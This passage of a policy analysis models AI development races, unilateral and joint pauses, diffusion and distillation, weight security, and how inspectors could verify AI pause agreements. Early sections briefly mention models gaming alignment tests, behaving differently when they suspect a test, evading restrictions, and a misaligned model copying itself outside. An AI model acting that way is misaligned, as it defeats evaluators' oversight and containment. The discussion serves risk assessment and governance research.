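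Evaluators have to estimate the hazard by counting smaller failures, such as a model breaking its instructions or trying to get around a restriction, because they can't measure it by waiting for catastrophes. They then have to assume that catastrophe becomes less likely in the same proportion as these failures become rarer. To be 95 percent confident, from the absence of a catastrophe alone, that a company's hazard was below 1 percent a month, a regulator would have to watch the company for about 300 months, or 25 years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

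Suppose they want to know whether the yield is as high as Gan assumes or half as high. Six months of research at the usual effort would cut the failure rate by 40 percent in the first case and by 23 percent in the second. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to see about 150 failures before the research, by a rough statistical calculation. At the rate in the UK institute's test, 9 failures in 43 runs, that would take about 700 runs before the research and another 700 after it. That is a lot of testing, but a company could automate much of it.

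The assumption about catastrophe is a harder problem, because developers may train a model until it stops failing the tests without making it any less likely to cause a disaster. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, observes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment tests. If it has, the measured yield will be too high, and a regulator who relied on it could set a hazard cap that delays development much longer than planned.

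Evaluators could reduce this error by keeping some tests out of training and by checking whether research also reduces failures in ordinary use, where models have less reason to suspect a test. Cotra would also have outside investigators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. She thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence. Other scientists could then judge whether a drop in failures reflects safer models or only better performance on tests.

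## Does security make a race safer or only protect the leader?

Security can lower the hazard by making theft harder. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, they also escape the legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to be careful. Some of the same security measures would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers, but they would not change the model's goals or how it behaves.

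Security also changes how long the leader can wait without being overtaken. The Armstrong model does not cover theft, but its formula can illustrate the effect. In the earlier example, the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If better security stops the second team from copying the leader's methods, and the lead grows to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 percent. If the security measures also slow the leader enough to lower its score by 0.1, the lead returns to 0.3 and the gain disappears. A modeller who counted security as one more precaution would miss the increase in the lead, because precautions in that model can only reduce a lead.

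### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his takeoff model. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader by publication, imitation or theft. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap in capability:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink, and so does the amount that the follower can learn from the leader. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

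ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ months

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower initially covers 16.7 units a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It would close the gap in six months if it kept that pace, but by then its speed has fallen to about 7.5 units a month and it still has 31 units to go. It needs 12 months in all, twice its original lag.

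Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent, rather than deriving the 12 months from data on diffusion. In the full model, where the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows, diffusion has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The required diffusion is sensitive to the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version, diffusion would supply 94 percent of progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

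Under these assumptions, the follower working on its own does research only as fast as the leader would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That seems low for a country with several well-funded AI companies, and a stronger follower would need less than 12 months.

The leader can also slow down without halting. If it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does, the follower never passes it, because diffusion stops once the two are level. In the main scenario, the leader needs to use only about 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. But keeping a lead this way does little for safety. With the usual safety effort, the leader takes 47 months to finish and the chance of catastrophe is 72 percent, most of it from the follower's models.

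### What the extra months are worth

If both countries race at full speed, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and moves the freed compute into safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. The next table shows what happens if someone then slows the follower.

| What changes | Follower's catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Chance with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
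|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Follower's own research runs 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion falls by half | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The second row shows a possible effect of chip export controls, and the third a possible effect of security. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points. Of this reduction, 4.4 points come from keeping the follower further behind, so its models reach dangerous levels later. The other 6.9 come from letting the leader pause about three months longer. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) At the rate of learning Gan assumes, those three months of safety research cut the hazard of the leader's later models by more than 40 percent.

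Even the 4.4 points depend on the leader pausing for a year, and security can achieve much less without a pause. A leader racing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, so removing the follower altogether would lower the total risk by only about 5 points, from 80 percent. If full speed instead carries a 25 percent risk, the follower adds about 3 points.

A leader might not use the extra time for restraint, though in the Armstrong model it does. Anthropic's policy gives a practical reason to expect similar behavior, since one of its promises to delay applies only while no competitor is close to having a comparable model. But keeping foreign rivals out does not change the race between companies at home. Each company in Gan's three-company model would still refuse any delay that removed less than 0.083 of cumulative hazard a month.

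The model also treats diffusion as a steady flow, whereas a theft of weights can close the whole gap at once. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that a developer cannot put much effort into safety without losing the race if thieves can copy its models immediately. If the chance of theft were 3 percent each month, a figure invented for illustration, a leader that paused for a year would have a 31 percent chance of losing its lead to theft, however slowly its methods spread.

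Security cannot hold a follower back indefinitely. Gan's equations imply that even if no knowledge reached the follower, it would catch up with a halted leader in about 20 months. More generally, Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it at a falling cost as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

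### Publishing everything instead

Gan's model of three companies suggests the opposite policy. If every company published every capability finding immediately, all three would work from the same frontier. None could arrive first, so moving faster would no longer improve a company's odds of winning.

Publication would also make each company take account of all the danger it adds. If a company did enough extra research to bring its own models forward by a month, it would bring everyone's forward by a month. Cumulative hazard would then rise by the full value of a month, *V*, instead of a third of it. The company would gain only *r*, the 0.25 percent from receiving its payoff a month earlier. It would therefore stop speeding up where

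*V* = *r*

which is also where the three companies would stop if they chose one research share together to maximise their joint payoff.

At that point, capability research receives 0.06 percent of compute, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent instead of 75. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, publication lowers the risk to about 4 percent. The companies slow down this much partly because the model leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs, so they lose almost nothing by waiting. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the 69-month figure.

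The result also holds only if companies publish all their findings immediately. If one company held its findings for three months before releasing them, its chance of winning under Gan's formula for the prize would rise from 33 to about 38.5 percent, and part of the reason to race would return. Gan notes that private research outside the shared frontier would have the same effect.

In the Armstrong model, sharing capability research has nearly the opposite effect. It would reduce the lead, *D*, to zero, and with it the leader's safety level, *D*/*e*. Two equally capable teams would each keep taking fewer precautions than the other until neither took any. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still get ahead by skipping precautions, whereas Gan's companies all keep the same safety effort and can get ahead only through capability research. Publishing capability research is therefore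 a risky way to slow a race unless it comes with a rule against cutting safety work.

Gan's result doesn't account for foreign rivals. In his own catch-up model, a foreign follower would take about 13.6 months to overtake companies that put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, assuming ordinary diffusion. If the companies published everything, the follower would overtake them sooner.

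The model also leaves out deliberate misuse, because its catastrophe comes from misaligned AI. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that some methods for improving a finished AI model are cheap and easy to apply. Small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. How long secrecy would delay such teams depends on what else they can get. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims to gain time by restricting access should name the people it affects, list their alternatives, and say which defences could be ready in the meantime.

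### What strong security costs

Most discussions of AI security use the five levels that RAND defined in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. The highest, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, estimates that full-scale Level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and says the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems to that standard. Nevo wants the government to develop the necessary tools now, which would not in itself slow AI progress, although using the tools could.

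The most detailed security plan so far is an industry task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would work on a network with no outside connections and keep model weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. These restrictions could prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centres, as they do now. One speculative alternative is to carry training updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day.

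The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. In Gan's scenario, if a developer decided at the start of the takeoff period, a third of that period would pass before the protection was ready. Buildings and specialised chips take longer, so the developer would need to have ordered them years earlier.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a separate set of five security levels for methods. The first two are mostly good security practice, and staff should hardly notice them. At the third, developers should expect noticeable limits on how they work. At the top levels, a company might restrict travel, forbid remote work and house researchers on site. Nobody could work in more than one of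 the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious problem because researchers in the field often combine ideas from several areas.

None of these sources quantifies how much slower developers would become. AI Lab Watch describes slower development as a large part of the downside of Level 5, but bases this on impressions from conversations with security specialists. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection would justify the lost productivity.

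Some of that slowdown would benefit everyone else. In Gan's main scenario, slower capability research early in the takeoff period lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a security programme that delayed the next model would also act as restraint. The company would still fall behind domestic rivals that spent less on security, which Nevo and AI Lab Watch both expect to discourage companies from investing in security alone.

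Security rules do more harm when they slow safety research. In the task force's plan, interpretability researchers who need direct access to the weights have to work inside the enclaves, where the company must test and approve all code before it runs. If security lengthened a leader's pause from 12 months to 15 but slowed safety research by more than about a fifth, the leader would learn less about safety than it would have in the shorter pause without those rules.

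Secrecy can also keep safety findings from the follower. This matters most if the follower's models remain dangerous after the leader finishes. Gan's main results assume they don't. When he drops that assumption, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent from racing. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47 percent.

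A developer cannot always share safety methods and keep capability methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss training on human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to respond. The technique made models better aligned and much more useful. If its inventors had kept it secret, their rivals would have had weaker models that were also harder to control. Strong security also hides a leader's progress from rivals, so it is harder for them to tell whether the leader is waiting.

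### The dispute over distillation

Diffusion became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in millions of exchanges, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens development.

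Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated distillation that could weaken American controls on chip sales. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and the US agencies accept that it has legitimate uses.

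The answer affects how long a leader could pause. Gan varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, while keeping the follower's six-month lag and initial speed the same.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Time to catch up with a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 6 months |

The case for a pause is therefore stronger if, as some American officials believe, distillation accounts for most of China's progress. A follower that depends on copying slows down when there is nothing new to copy, and security can slow it further. If the follower does most of its own research, a leader that halts has less time before the follower catches up, and security adds little to that time. At a diffusion share of 41 percent, Gan's equations imply that halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time by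 less than a month, compared with 2.9 months in the main scenario.

Protecting the weights would do little to stop distillation, because distillation uses a model's outputs, and companies sell access to those. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A developer could also keep its strongest model off the market, but it would lose the revenue from that model.

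## Which levers can rivals observe, and what does that change?

A developer that keeps its strongest model off the market also hides how fast it is moving, so its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has paused or is secretly moving quickly. Companies or countries that want to slow down together need some way to tell the difference, and the evidence an inspector would need depends on the lever.

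Gan lists what a regulator must observe to enforce each of his rules. The next table adapts that list and adds an example of how a developer might cheat.

| What the developer promises | What an inspector has to confirm | How the developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| To pause capability research | No compute trains or improves models | Train at an undeclared site |
| To limit capability research to a share of compute | How the developer classifies its compute | Record research as work for customers |
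| To give safety research a share of compute | Safety compute really does safety research | Relabel capability projects |
| To use only older models for research | Which model does the research | Use the new model quietly |
| To keep the monthly hazard below a cap | The hazard itself | Train models to pass the tests |

### Chips are easier to check than research

Gan cites earlier work which found that outsiders can detect and monitor compute, and can tell training from inference (running a finished model). Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of space and electricity. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause by the United States and China, relies on this. As Gan describes it, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

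A chip count shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it uses the chips for. Distinguishing training from inference helps, but less so once AI does much of the research. A model that designs and tests its successor is running inference, so its chips may look much like chips that serve customers. Inspectors could therefore confirm a halt to large training runs more easily than a limit on all capability research.

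Safety research is harder still to verify. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to explain why states have managed to limit some and not others. It considers how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but a close look reveals many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

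Long-range missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have a narrow use, and states have agreed to limit them. Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but nuclear facilities have a narrow use, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and have many uses, and almost no agreement covers technologies of this kind. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same group, which they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

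They are pessimistic about telling military AI from civilian AI. A pause on large training runs doesn't depend on that distinction, so its prospects are probably better. But the same reasoning applies strongly to safety research, which uses the same chips, people and code as capability research. A company can switch a cluster from one to the other without moving anything. An inspector would have to read the experiments to tell the two apart, and those are among the secrets a company most wants to protect.

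### Restraint that a rival can answer

A developer can slow down on the condition that its rival does too. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, two firms keep to a safe pace as long as both have always done so, and race forever if either departs from it. The threat works only if each firm can see when the other departs. If the firms had promised safety research instead, neither could tell when the other had broken its promise, so each could spend less than it promised without setting off a race. Slowing down can therefore get a rival to slow down too, even when a month of safety research would reduce the danger more than a month of delay.

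States have tended to limit what they can check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the great powers between the world wars limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. Spies could count large ships under construction without inspections. An AI agreement might similarly limit large training runs because inspectors can find them, whether or not that is the most useful lever.

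Safety research could still be part of a bargain if a developer hands over the results. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard can resume racing if it stops. The deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. The discoveries in this model are not specifically about safety, but safety methods would suit such a deal because a rival can test them, unlike claims about a research budget.

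### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Better information about rivals does not always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues model three versions of a race in which precautions lower a team's score. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. As before, a larger µ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

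| Enmity | µ | No team knows anything | Each team knows only its own capability | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every row when the teams have no information. Each team then thinks it has an even chance of winning. Dropping a precaution improves that chance only slightly, but makes a disaster more likely if the team wins.

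A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*) when it has one rival, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the fewest precautions. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, and the chance of that falls quickly as µ grows and capability matters more. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. These also become rarer as µ grows, but more slowly, so public knowledge is the most dangerous condition when capability matters a lot. When capability matters less and enmity is moderate, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

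The public-knowledge figures are for the safest equilibrium. If the second team has already dropped all its precautions, the risks at half enmity rise from 42 to 67 percent and from 23 to 42 percent. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge in both rows.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should sometimes keep knowledge of their capabilities to themselves, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In 2013 they could argue that AI researchers knew their own resources but had little idea what it would take to build a powerful AI. Companies now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores, so complete ignorance of capabilities is no longer a realistic goal.

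### Luck changes the answer

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-state version. If one state's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × *k*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is about 52 percent at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 99 percent at *m* = 50.

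More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state is more likely to win by cutting corners. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at *m* = 6.

Making luck more important increases caution most when states know they are close in capability. When luck matters little and the states are equal, a tiny cut in precautions can turn an even chance into a near-certain win. As luck matters more, the same cut gains little, so both states become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less at first, because the likely winner is usually some way ahead and a little luck hardly changes its chances.

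Emery-Xu and colleagues find that adding luck also leaves only one equilibrium when teams know each other's capabilities, whatever the value of *m*. As luck disappears, this equilibrium approaches the safest of the original equilibria. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level approaches 0.6 and the laggard's approaches 0.3.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into progress. That probably describes today's AI companies better than it describes atomic scientists in 1940, who disagreed about whether a bomb needed one pound of uranium-235 or 44 tons.

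They use historical cases to show that information can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was in a close race, and it sped up its satellite programme. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence about which is more common. The missile case is also more relevant to how many weapons a state builds than to how carefully it develops them.

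### Detecting a broken promise

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once, so no team can respond to another's choice. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which makes information about a rival more useful. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a developer keeps each new AI model hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, and the rival learns of it only when it is released.

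Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at the safe speed, *g*, and one secretly switches to full speed, 1. If its rival takes time *L* to notice, the cheater will have built a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. The rival then switches to full speed too, but it cannot close the gap, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

The outcome depends on the hazard that firms face above the safety threshold. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.8, as before, with a constant hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, keeping to the safe pace is worth 1/2.2, or about 0.455. Cheating is worth 0.435 if the rival notices immediately and 0.476 if it never does. The two options are worth the same at a detection lag of 0.31, so the firms can sustain the safe pace only if the lag is no longer than that. The next table applies the same formulas to other hazards.

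| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 or more | Any |

(The lags are in the model's own units of time, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.)

When the hazard is low, a firm gains by cheating even if its rival responds immediately. When the hazard is high, a firm whose rival keeps to the safe pace does best to keep to it too, even if the rival would never notice cheating. Between those extremes, the better choice depends on how quickly the rival detects cheating. But both firms racing is still an equilibrium however high the hazard and however fast the detection, so neither guarantees restraint.

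Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag. This would help only if their findings reached the rival, or a regulator who can respond, before the cheater had gained much. The model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its release. If it were dangerous earlier, cheating would be less attractive, but people outside the company could face the danger before they knew the system existed.

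Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model and does harm in Armstrong's because the players learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn each other's positions before making a single choice, so a team can find out that cutting corners would win the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken its promise while they can still respond. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some reason to think such responses matter, since players tended to copy a rival's last move.

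An inspector could try to provide only the useful kind of information, such as confirming that no training run had exceeded an agreed size while keeping the scores of unreleased models private. The separation would not be perfect, because a chip count that helps show whether a country is preparing to cheat also helps its rival judge how close the race is.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan's model of an agreement between two countries puts a price on detection. Each country can pause or secretly advance. The values of the outcomes come from four assumptions:

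- Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race.
- A country that secretly advances without an answer from its rival gets all the control.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.
- Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2.

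If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. If one cheats and the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

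Now suppose that inspectors discover cheating at a rate of *m* per month. A discovery is useful only within the response window, *w*, the number of months in which the other country can still restart and keep its position. The cheater escapes discovery for that long with probability e^(−*m* × *w*). If it escapes, it gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it, its rival restarts and the cheater gets 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

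2.5 ≥ 1 + e^(−*m* × *w*) × (3.2 − 1)

which simplifies to

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

The 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs.

Monitoring also has to be affordable. Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement, because it gets 2.5 instead of 1. If monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, neither will agree to more than

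*m* = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 a month

An agreement can meet both conditions only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower's window for a secret advance is 12 months, so the countries need *m* = 0.032. Inspectors would then take 31 months on average to discover cheating, and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. That is enough to deter a country that calculates as Gan assumes, because the gain from cheating is modest compared with the loss from a race. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. To cut that to 10 percent, the countries would need *m* = 0.19, about three and a half times the most that either would accept.

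The threat to restart must also be credible. After discovering a cheater, a country gets 1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. If a race were dangerous enough, the country would prefer to wait, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

### An agreement with a clock

Both countries' models stay the same during the pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If compute doubles every six months, a country that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times the compute it had when the pause began. It can therefore catch up with the leader's frozen model sooner than if it had cheated at the start.

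| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries, although the gap between their models has not changed.

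The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan varies them one at a time for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
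| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

With half-price monitoring, this game stops describing the choice at month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail then. By that point, the rest of the planned pause is only as long as a cheater would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before the cheater overtook it.

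The diffusion figures mean that the dispute over distillation affects how long an agreement could last, as well as how long a leader could pause alone.

Matching safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month joint pause, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, so each country will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough.

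This gain depends on verifying safety research, which is the hardest lever to observe. According to Gan, matching research makes the agreement last longer if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent, and shortens the agreement if the cost rises by more. He thinks the added cost could be small if the same inspections cover both the pause and the research. That seems optimistic, because an inspector can confirm that a training run has stopped without understanding what the safety researchers are doing.

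Growing compute closes the window for a pause, and chips are one of the easier things to count. In Gan's equations, a follower whose research capacity stayed constant would not catch up any faster later in the pause. An agreement to pause that also stopped the growth of compute could therefore keep the window open, although better algorithms would still shorten it.

### How far the dates can be trusted

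The risks in Gan's game are lower than in his takeoff scenario, where a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader developing at full speed alone carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can last only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 5.3.

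Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its paused model. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader but doesn't reach the end of the takeoff period first, because the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and finishes in month 39.6. If only the finish mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The dates therefore apply to a race in which even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the country ahead could use it for military purposes.

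Even so, a lasting agreement could greatly reduce the risk. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than a year, while a joint pause can continue, lowering the chance to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period. If the follower's models remain dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

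### Inspections that expose a country

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, such as inspectors' work. Coe and Vaynman consider that cost negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict. In their model, the main problem with monitoring is that it can help a rival attack.

For an agreement to work, inspectors must see enough to detect cheating quickly, but not so much that their own country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If detecting cheating requires revealing more than is safe, no level of monitoring will work, even if inspections are free and both countries would be better off with a deal.

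One of Coe and Vaynman's main examples is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made it impossible to reassure the world that the programmes were over, and contributed to the war in 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in negotiations between the great powers before the Second World War and between the United States and the Soviet Union after it. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

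Inspections of AI development could reveal at least as much. An inspector who checks a training run might learn the developer's methods or find a way to steal the weights. Even a list of data centres could be dangerous, because a rival could use it to choose targets. Fudenberg and Koh note that some proposals rely on the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

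If the security risk from this exposure cost each country as much as the inspections themselves, the total cost of monitoring would double, and Gan's example agreement could not start. This estimate probably understates the problem, because the exposed information would also give the inspecting country a new reason to break the agreement.

Past agreements have limited what inspectors could learn. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed highly intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. For AI, countries could restrict large training runs to a few sites that do no military work, so that inspectors visiting them would learn little else. An inspector at such a site could confirm, without reading anyone's research, that no large run was under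 way. To verify that rivals were matching each other's safety research, the inspector would still have to read it.

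## Which policies look better or worse once the levers are separate?

Even without an agreement that inspectors can verify, one company can slow down by itself, or a government can impose a rule on all the companies in its country. The effect of either restriction depends on what developers outside it do, and on whether it covers safety research as well as speed.

### One company holds back

Gan works out what happens when one of three racing companies commits to less capability research and the other two choose their best responses. The next table gives his results, along with the restrained company's chance of winning the prize, calculated here from his formula.

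| Capability research at the restrained company | At each rival | Restrained company's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three use the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The last row uses the share that the three companies would choose together. A single company that adopts this share achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would, mostly through its own models. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to 61 percent.

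If one company holds back this far on its own, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth and each rival's roughly doubles. Under the common rule, every company's expected payoff more than triples. These payoffs exclude revenue from customers. A company can therefore have good reason to ask for a common rule even if it has little reason to hold back before its rivals do.

Rivals may also respond by speeding up. When one of three companies slows a little, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. The contest is then closer for each rival, so an extra month of head start improves its chances by more, which favours speed. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. The two effects cancel when the prize is worth three times the stake that each company keeps if it loses, which is the ratio Gan assumes. Rivals speed up if the prize is smaller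 than that and slow down if it is larger.

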